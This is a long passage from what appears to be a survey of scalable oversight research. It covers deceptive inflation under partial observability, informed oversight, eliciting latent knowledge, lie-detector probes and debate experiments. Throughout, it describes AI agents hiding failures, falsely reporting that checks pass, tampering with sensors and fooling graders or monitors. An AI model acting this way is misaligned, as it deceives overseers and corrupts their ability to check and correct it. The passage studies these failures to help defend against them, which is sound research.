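| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Attempts CUDA with normal logging | Stops after the drivers (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with verbose logging | Installs quietly (optimal) |

Including the beliefs gave the optimal policy in three of the four settings, while assuming a full view gave it in none. Including the beliefs failed only in the CUDA example, where the ambiguity remains. The ambiguity also remains in the other CUDA setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

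Correcting for the evaluator's partial view can even make matters worse. Suppose two actions worth 1 each look identical and a third action, worth 2, looks different. A reward model built on the assumption that the evaluator sees everything correctly ranks the third action highest. If the evaluator thinks the two identical-looking actions are equally likely, a reward model that accounts for this belief could just as well assign them 11 and −9, since their average is still 1. Training would then favour the action assigned 11, which is worth only 1.

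Nobody would know a real evaluator's beliefs as exactly as these simulations assume. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives bounds for a related problem, in which the agent itself receives noisy observations of a hidden state. Neither result shows how to determine what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues also mention letting the evaluator query the agent about hidden facts. This would remove the need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but it raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

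### An evaluator who knows the policy

The evaluator makes mistakes in the CUDA example because it uses the same q for every agent. Suppose it knew exactly how the agent behaves and how often installations succeed, and reasoned perfectly about probabilities. If the agent always hid errors, the evaluator would treat every silent log as a hidden failure. With installations succeeding half the time and r = 1, the apparent return would be 3, which is the true value. If the agent always stopped after the drivers, the evaluator would correctly count the same log as 1.

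Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for such an evaluator, whatever the evaluator observes. Even an evaluator who saw nothing could calculate the policy's average return and report it. Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, and it is even less realistic during training because the policy keeps changing. The result is also only about averages. If an agent sometimes hides a failure and sometimes stops early, its silent logs all get the same score, so the feedback on them cannot teach it to prefer either behavior.

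*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a human and an AI assistant share the same goals but see different things. A human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the environment can form well-calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes with what the human sees. The interference leaves the human less certain but not systematically wrong. If the assistant is still learning, the human can form calibrated beliefs from the assistant's starting policy and the rule for updating that policy.

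They also show that an assistant may have good reason to limit what the human sees. It may need to signal something only it knows through its choice of what to show. Or the human may make more mistakes when given complete information, and so decide better after seeing less. This second case is a reason not to assume that an evaluator who sees more will always judge better.

### Adding reports to the model

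In Lang and colleagues' model, what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world. The agent can suppress an error message but can't write a false one. Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude cases such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing.

A formal model can represent misreporting only if the grader's observations depend on the agent's actions, including what it writes. Emmons and colleagues let the human's observations depend on the assistant's actions, and define a version of their game with a message channel. Li and colleagues make the evaluator's observation a function of the whole trajectory, including actions.

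The evaluator then also needs a belief about how much to trust a message. In the pipeline example, suppose the evaluator reads that all checks pass, finds files that look complete, and assigns probability t to the claim being true. The apparent return is then t times the value of a real repair plus (1 − t) times the value of a failed repair with a false report. Every agent that writes this message and leaves such files gets the same apparent return. The agent in the CUDA example needs a special command to hide an error, but writing a false sentence takes no more effort than writing a true one.

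The proof of the theorem survives this change, because it uses only the difference between the apparent and true return of each trajectory and never the source of the view. Li and colleagues restate the result as an inequality. Let Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) be the evaluation error for a policy. If π_obs maximizes the apparent return but not the true return, and π\* maximizes the true return, then

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − J(π_obs).

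The inferior policy must gain at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true return. In the CUDA example at q = 0.5, hiding errors gains 1.5 from evaluation error and loses 0.5 in true return.

The theorem also requires the true return to count a false report as a harm. If r = 0 in the CUDA example, a hidden failure is no worse than a logged one, so both ways of installing CUDA have the same true return. Training still favours hiding errors at any q below 1, and this behaviour still fits the definition of deceptive inflation. But the theorem no longer applies, because the policy that training selects is optimal under the true return. A developer who measures true success only by whether the software works would see no loss.

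### Evaluators who see everything and misjudge it

Evaluators with a full view can still hold incorrect beliefs. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong whenever evaluators are significantly uncertain about what happened or about future consequences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers evaluators who misjudge the agent's capabilities, and bounds how much this can reduce the trained agent's return.

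*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the original model to cover misunderstanding by the evaluator. It describes the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, because nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events in a complex environment. For a piece of code, the features might be whether it is valid, simple, free of syntax errors and free of security vulnerabilities. The true return depends on which features the code has, while the apparent return depends on which features the evaluator thinks it has.

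In one example, an evaluator reads four pieces of code in full. One contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. The evaluator believes that none of them has a vulnerability, so the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities would explain the feedback as well as the true one.

The remedy in this example is to include another piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. The feedback on it shows how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so the inferred return can account for the one the evaluator missed. In general, the true feature description of every possible trajectory must be a linear combination of the feature descriptions in the evaluator's mind. Evaluators can therefore make mistakes on some episodes without ruining the inference. But the inference requires knowing which features each episode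 has and which ones the evaluator perceived.

Lang and Forré relax this requirement. An approximate model of the evaluator is enough if it can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the exact model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the features that people care about. Their work is entirely theoretical.

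Li and colleagues tested this with trained language models. In one setting, the agent plays a professional with a hidden motive or a mistake that only the agent knows about, and a user asks about it. After training on reward alone, three small models deceived the user in 93.4%, 76.7% and 30.9% of cases, according to a judge model that agreed with human labels 93.3% of the time. They then added their full-trajectory monitor and its verifier. With a monitor that stayed fixed during training, the rates were 60.4%, 22.4% and 96.6%. With a monitor that trained alongside the agent, they were 6.3%, 9.4% and 7.2%. Results varied widely within each condition, but the fixed monitor did far worse than the co-trained one even though both had access to the same trajectories.

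Li and colleagues prove that agents can stay honest under a fallible verifier if the verifier's average error on any accusation is less than half the score for a correct accusation, and the penalties are large enough. They compared six verifiers on the search task with the forbidden source of answers. Four met the error limit, and the agents trained with them used the source in less than 0.5% of cases. The other two exceeded the limit, and their agents used the source almost every time. These results support the theory but don't confirm it exactly, because the limit applies to the verifier's worst-case error, which the experiment estimated from overall error rates.

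## Seeing what the agent saw and knowing what it knows

### The informed oversight problem

A grader that receives the complete trajectory may still misjudge it, because the agent can know things about its work that the trajectory doesn't show. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in 2016.

The problem involves two agents. One chooses an action y and the other acts as its grader. The grader may well be the more capable of the two. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short statement of the problem from a reference site on AI alignment, U(y) stands for how good the action really is and B(y) for the reward. The grader wants the agent to do its best to raise U(y). For that, B(y) must be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which one can write as

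E[B(y) | k] = E[U(y) | k] for every action y,

where k is everything the agent knows. If this holds, the agent can't predict any error in its reward, and the action with the highest expected reward is also the one it expects to be best.

Suppose the agent expects a thorough repair of the data pipeline to be worth 0.6 and score 0.6, and a cosmetic repair to be worth 0.2 but score 0.8. The grader's scores could still be right on average across all the repairs it sees. But the agent knows which kind it is submitting, so it expects a higher score for the cosmetic repair.

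Christiano first illustrated the problem with an agent that has to make original art. If it copies an obscure picture, it has information about where the picture came from. The grader sees only the result and, even if it is the better artist, may never have come across the source. A full transcript would expose the copying if the agent looked the picture up during the episode, but not if it reproduced the picture from what it learned in training.

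Two of Arbital's examples show that the difficulty varies with the kind of claim. In one, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over a few of the cells. The grader can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions differ from the agent's, so it can't tell whether those cells belong to any complete solution. The agent can show that they do by revealing the rest. In the other, the grader wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden message but has no way to detect one, and the agent has nothing to reveal that would help. As a commenter there pointed out, a short proof can show that a picture is bad, but no short proof shows that it is good. An agent's report has the same asymmetry, because one wrong total proves that the sales table is faulty, but no comparable proof shows that the table is free of errors.

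In a later restatement, Christiano described an agent that defends a computer system. The owner rewards the agent whenever no attack seems to have taken place, so the agent can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by keeping the owner from noticing them. Showing the owner all the network traffic doesn't remove the second option, because the traffic means very little to an owner who doesn't understand what it does. Christiano concluded that the grader must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is.

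The grader needs to know the facts that the agent has learned, but it doesn't need a full account of how the network computes. Christiano compared this to linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting the line is much easier than designing one by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

### How the same record can tell the agent more

Part of the agent's advantage comes from training, which over many episodes preserves whatever helps the agent choose well, including regularities that nobody has put into words. A grader that starts each episode from a fixed state of knowledge lacks this experience. Developers could give the grader the same training data, but Christiano saw no guarantee that the grader's explicit methods would extract everything from it that training had.

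An agent may also be better than its grader at interpreting a particular kind of data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. A person receives both feeds live, and so observes what the drone observes. But the person can't interpret the scanner's point cloud, which the drone can use to estimate the size and distance of nearby objects.

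Longer reasoning can have the same effect. An agent might spend hours tracing a fault through a program that the grader reads in two minutes. The grader could in principle repeat the work, but it would have to know which of many possible lines of inquiry to follow.

### Rejecting what the grader doesn't understand

In an online discussion of Christiano's restatement, a sceptical reader asked why the grader couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions reliably have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent forbidden to take them will do worse than agents trained without the restriction, so developers will be tempted to drop it. Actions also don't divide neatly into those the grader understands and those it doesn't, because any real action has many consequences that the grader can foresee and many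 that it can't.

The reader also suggested having the agent explain each action. Christiano doubted that this would reward the right thing, because the agent would learn to convince the grader that an action is good, which is a different skill from choosing good actions.

A harder objection was that people who make their own decisions also overlook bad consequences, so it isn't obvious why delegating to an agent is worse. Christiano answered that people who come up with a sophisticated plan themselves generally understand why it works, unless they were lucky or found it by a very powerful search. The reader wasn't fully persuaded, because someone with an imperfect attack detector might try many defences, keep the one that stops the detector's alerts, and so fool themselves with no agent involved. This seems right, but it doesn't weaken the case for informed oversight, because reinforcement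 learning is this kind of search, with far more attempts than a person would make.

A grader that knows everything the agent knows is also likely to be expensive. Christiano thought that developers could afford it if they used it rarely enough. For example, if grading an episode costs ten times as much as running the agent for one, developers could keep the total cost of grading below the cost of running the agent by grading fewer than one episode in ten.

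### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows, rather than how a grader could come to know it. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge whether a predicted video looks good, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video looks best.

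Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The people judging the video have the same footage and list of actions as the predictor, but the actions are too complicated for them to follow. The predictor has to account for the tampering to correctly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. So the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in the network's internal states, although it never appears in the output.

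Christiano and colleagues propose extracting this information with a reporter, a second output of the same network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. If someone asked whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and the reporter truthfully answered "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

Training might produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For instance, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator would search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

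| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber gives up and leaves | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A fake replaces the diamond and nobody could tell | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward correct answers to questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. This training data doesn't favour either reporter, because the questions people can answer confidently come only from situations like the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and so get the same score.

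Mistakes by the people who label the data make matters worse. Suppose they answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong. A perfect direct translator disagrees with the labels 20 times, while a perfect human simulator reproduces every mistake, so training would favour the simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general version of this result. It represents the agent's environment as a diagram of causes and effects in which developers can observe only some of the variables. They can't base feedback directly on the others, so an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can do as well in training as an honest one. Under the theorem, no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training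 would succeed in practice, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data on which the two reporters would give different answers. They treated the search as a game in which one player proposes a method and the other describes a plausible world where it fails.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and the observers don't think of it, a reporter that imitates the observers will be wrong. But a reporter could match the operator's answers by imitating an ideal observer who thinks of all hundred, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

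Another approach is to use AI assistants to extend what people understand, through debate or similar methods, so that the correct answers cover stranger attacks. The objection is that assistants might need far more computing to explain the predictor's knowledge than training needed to find it, since training only adjusted numbers until the predictions came out right. In that case, developers will end up with a predictor that knows more than their assistants can explain.

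A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. The best picture might not include familiar objects such as diamonds and robbers, in which case nobody could use it to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*, and regard it as a crucial part of ELK.

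In this game, a method loses once anyone describes a case where it fails, however unlikely. The counterexamples therefore don't show that training on easy questions would fail with real models. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that it would work, since translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer. But they wanted a method that would keep working however capable the models became.

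### What more sensors can add

The vault's owners could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues consider many independent sensors a sensible precaution, especially if they watch one another, but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might fool every sensor, and continually adding more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI would be an unstable arrangement.

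Each new sensor rules out some ways of tampering but doesn't remove the human simulator, which can predict the readings of all the sensors and work out what a person would conclude from them. No number of sensors can expose a fake diamond that behaves like a real one under every test. People could investigate after the event, but they might then be using instruments the system has already altered.

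Developers can improve their chances by holding some sensors back until the vault's AI has finished training. If they then install a new camera that nothing in the training data hinted at, the AI's learned habits are unlikely to account for that particular camera. The advantage shrinks if the AI can notice the camera or infer from the developers' past behaviour where they would put one.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) brought this version of the problem to real language models with 350 million to 16 billion parameters. Each task has several measurements that depend on a single underlying fact. The hope is that a model has to work out this fact to predict the measurements, and will therefore represent it internally, where other methods can find it. Several measurements can also give stronger evidence of tampering than one, for instance when they are inconsistent.

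A software agent's sensors include test logs, lists of opened files and records of network traffic. A grader can use these to answer many of its questions about a report.

### Two questions about a repair

In the pipeline example, a log that the agent can't alter is enough to establish whether all checks passed. If the log records Tuesday's total as £18,240 in the table and £18,910 in the live database, a short program can reject the agent's claim that they passed. It doesn't matter how much the agent knows about databases or how long it thought, because the claim is about an event that the log recorded.

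Now suppose that the check passes, and the agent reports that the daily totals are correct. The shop is in New York and stays open until 9 p.m., but its database records times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of New York in winter. The pipeline groups sales by UTC date, so anything sold after 7 p.m. counts towards the next day. On Thursday the shop takes $6,000, including $900 after 7 p.m. On Friday it takes $10,000, including $1,500 after 7 p.m. The table's total for Friday is

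10,000 − 1,500 + 900 = $9,400.

The check queries the live database and also groups sales by UTC date. It gets $9,400 as well, and passes.

Nothing in this trajectory contradicts the agent's report, so a grader with the entire record may accept the totals even if the agent has recognised the error. In the vault example's terms, a direct translator would report Friday's total as wrong, while a human simulator would report it as right because an engineer reading the log would think so. If the company's engineers have approved tables like this for months, training on their approvals would reward the simulator.

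Once somebody asks whether the totals follow the shop's own dates, the grader can answer with one query, but it lacked the knowledge to see that the question was worth asking. Verifying other claims takes more than one good question.

| Claim in the report | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| "All checks pass" | A log that the agent can't alter |
| "I read every file before editing" | A record of the files it opened |
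| "The change affects no other program" | The full code, and the effort to trace every use of the table |
| "The daily totals are correct" | The code and data, and knowing to ask about time zones |
| "This forecast will hold up in December" | Judgement about how the shop's sales behave, which may exist only in the agent's weights |

ELK in its original form is meant for questions with plain answers. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the ELK report, Ajeya Cotra explained that people don't need to be able to understand how a theft was done, as long as they can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room. Charlie Steiner accepted this for judgements that people are basically competent to make, but worried about assuming such competence everywhere. Even "the same diamond" depends partly on how people define it, and a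 system under pressure to look good may find cases where the definition fails.

"Is this result sound?" is a much looser question than whether a diamond is in a room, because it mixes facts about the world with standards of good work, and experts can disagree about the standards. A grader would do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether late sales count towards the right day, but again someone has to think of those questions.

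### Experiments with known answers

Experiments on ELK need questions that researchers can answer and the method can't look up, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the method worked. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona inside a model to disclose what the model knows, reviews this research. In one early study, researchers trained "quirky" models that gave wrong answers, and could still recover the right ones using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states.

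Later studies also report success when somebody knows the answer. *MechELK* (2026) locates the internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's behaviour, and uses them to elicit that knowledge. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A second model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective techniques in every setting needed no access to the model's internal states. They supplied the opening words of a reply, and the model revealed the secret as it continued. The result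 is encouraging for graders that can question an agent, but the researchers had planted each secret. An agent that had picked up an unusual regularity in sales data might be unable to put it into words, even when given the start of a reply.

### Knowledge without human labels

Other researchers try to draw out what a model knows without any human answers that it could learn to imitate. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label a set of statements as true or false by searching for the labels that best fit together. Their method gives a set of labels the score

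αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. α sets the balance between P and I. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-scoring labels the search could find.

Models trained this way matched models trained on correct labels in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. The method also reached about 80% accuracy at judging which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task where models are much better than people. Human annotators reached 60%. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched a version trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

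The method finds whatever idea best organises the examples for the model, which may not be the one the developer has in mind. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. That failure is harmless, because no model could have had information about the preference. It would be more worrying if the method found a different idea that usually agrees with the truth.

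In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in several methods that use no labels, including one that is related to Wen and colleagues' method but needs less compute, and in methods that train on easy labelled questions with the aim of generalising from them. No method did reliably well. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

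Another of their tests resembles grading agents. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after seeing training examples that were 99% or 100% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect, none of the methods that learned from these examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained on a separate set of easy questions scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

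The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because developers would use these methods where they had no correct answers to check against. Their study didn't cover every approach, and some of its data sets were artificial.

### Truth and what the listener expects

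In ordinary text, true statements are usually the ones a listener expects and accepts. A probe trained on such text may therefore learn what the listener expects instead of what is true, which is another form of the human simulator's mistake. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated the two by telling Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements became the expected ones. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on this reversed test and on lies told to please the user.

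von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight probes from earlier research. Many of them failed to flag the character's falsehoods, especially when they had to tell right answers from wrong ones given by the same character. The researchers then built data sets in which truth went against some other property. Many of the probes turned out to follow whether the model was obeying its instructions, or how likely its answer was. This matters for agents because "all checks pass" is a likely thing to write at the end of a repair and also what the user asked for. A probe that relied on either property could approve the false report. Using such probes to set rewards raises further problems, since training may change the internal states they read.

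Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model during training how good its grader is. In their main test, a model judges a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. It earns 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and s for wrongly accepting it. The value s represents how easily the grader is swayed and varies between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. When s is above 1, flattering the user earns more than being honest. Each prompt includes a label that describes the grader's weakness. After training, the model receives a label it has never seen, for a grader that can't be swayed at all.

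Models trained with these labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Their accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the label well, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before. The researchers describe the experiments as small proofs of concept. The test shows that a model can extrapolate to a stricter grader, but it couldn't have shown whether the model reported what it knew or simulated a careful human, because anyone can check a one-digit sum and both approaches would give the same answers.

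The Alignment Research Center is still working on the original problem, looking for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, derived from their internal workings. Christiano returned to lead it in 2026 and set out the plan in *Returning to ARC*. Such an explanation might show, for example, that a model answers accurately only because it believes it is in training, which would let researchers predict when its answers will stop being accurate. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, and Christiano thinks this is less likely than not. He gives the plan about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes the researchers working on it.

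## Debate, critiques and confessions as ways to inform the grader

Another model could raise issues that the grader would overlook, such as time zones. Much research on scalable oversight builds on this idea. A model that has more information than the grader supplies the missing facts, and the grader only has to check them. This model may be an opponent that is rewarded when the agent loses, or a critic that reviews the agent's work. The agent can also supply the facts itself if it is rewarded for confessing what it did wrong.

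### Two models argue before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question and can reply to each other. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer, which determines both debaters' rewards. Each debater therefore gains by exposing the other's false claims. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

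In the pipeline example, the agent claims that the daily totals are correct. An opponent that knew about the time-zone error could reply that the table counts a sale made at 8 p.m. on Friday as a Saturday sale. The judge could confirm this with one query.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer dispute, over a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation covers a different version from the one the company runs. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs, without having to understand the whole change.

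### Debaters with a text the judge can't see

Early experiments tested whether debate could make up for information the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story, typically around 5,000 words long, and a question about it. One copy argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story.

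The debate lasted three rounds, and each debater could write at most 150 words per round. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quote as verified if it matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotes. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

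| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The last figure for human judges is an estimate from earlier work on the same questions. Human judges who read a debate came close to that figure without seeing the story. When they chose wrongly, it was most often because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotes.

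Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This difference matters because training on a judge's verdicts rewards persuasiveness. A grader that reads only an agent's report of its own work is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

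Khan and colleagues expect that without the verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. In place of these quotes, an agent's grader would need a log that the agent can't alter.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of equal or lower ability. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. On those tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than with the question alone. But every judge did best when it received the article, which makes debate a poor substitute for giving a grader information that the developer could share directly.

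### Judges with the same information as the debaters

Debate has a more distinctive use when the judge has all the material but can't make full use of it, though the evidence for this use is weaker. Six of the tasks in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues involved no hidden article. On the five that were text-only, debate again beat consultancy, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was small or absent. Debate made GPT-3.5 a more accurate judge (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

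In a further comparison, the model could choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an agent reports on its work. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it argued unopposed, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often but also doubted correct ones slightly more.

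Debate may help people more than it helps models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each human judge chose one statement from a pair, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

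Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, but did not improve after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a grader with 57.6% accuracy would still reward the wrong side in more than two debates out of five. The judges were much less accurate than those in the study by Khan and colleagues, perhaps partly because these debaters had no hidden text from which to offer verified quotes.

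Model judges gave mixed results. When no starting belief was induced, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of significance. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. In panels of copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct one.

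### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater can expose a false argument only if it can find the false step. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way this can fail, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, though finding the flaw would take more computation than either has.

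Suppose the pipeline agent claims that its change affects no other program in the company, and supports this with 200 subclaims that would each take days to check. One of them is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong because another program broke, but can't tell which subclaim to attack. If the debate continues on only one subclaim, an opponent that chooses at random has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the false one. The agent can make this argument without knowing which subclaim is false.

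The judge can't solve this by accepting the opponent's claim that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat any long, honest argument. The problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, and the safety case sketch treats it as the main way debate could fail to reach the conclusion that a full examination of the argument would reach.

One reply is to make the debater write out its whole argument in a form that people can check. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. That would give up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument.

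Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. A prover that has hidden a flaw it can't locate can't reliably find a mistaken probability either, so the estimator wins.

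In the example, the estimator could give each of the 200 subclaims a probability of 99.5%, which is right on average because one in 200 is false. If errors were independent, the chance that all 200 subclaims hold would be only

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so the judge would have no reason to accept the conclusion.

The same arithmetic can defeat an honest prover. Even if all 200 subclaims are true, the estimator can make the conclusion look doubtful by setting each probability half a percentage point too low, and correcting any one probability hardly changes the result. The honest prover therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. For a program, the prover might provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one test.

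The researchers prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and made of subclaims that the prover can settle. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation, even when the argument is unstable. The method therefore errs towards rejecting correct work, and an agent whose honest case rests on a long, delicate chain of reasoning would not be rewarded. The researchers have since corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The proofs don't establish that models would learn these strategies in training.

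### A single critique

A critic that reviews the work once takes less computation than a debate. Earlier studies found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how a critic affected model judges deciding whether a stronger model's solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw both the problem and the solution. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

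Judges received a score from 0 to 100 for how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with letting the stronger model defend its solution unopposed, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. Where the critic helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed) by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. A single critique produced most of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

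In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

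### Training with a critic

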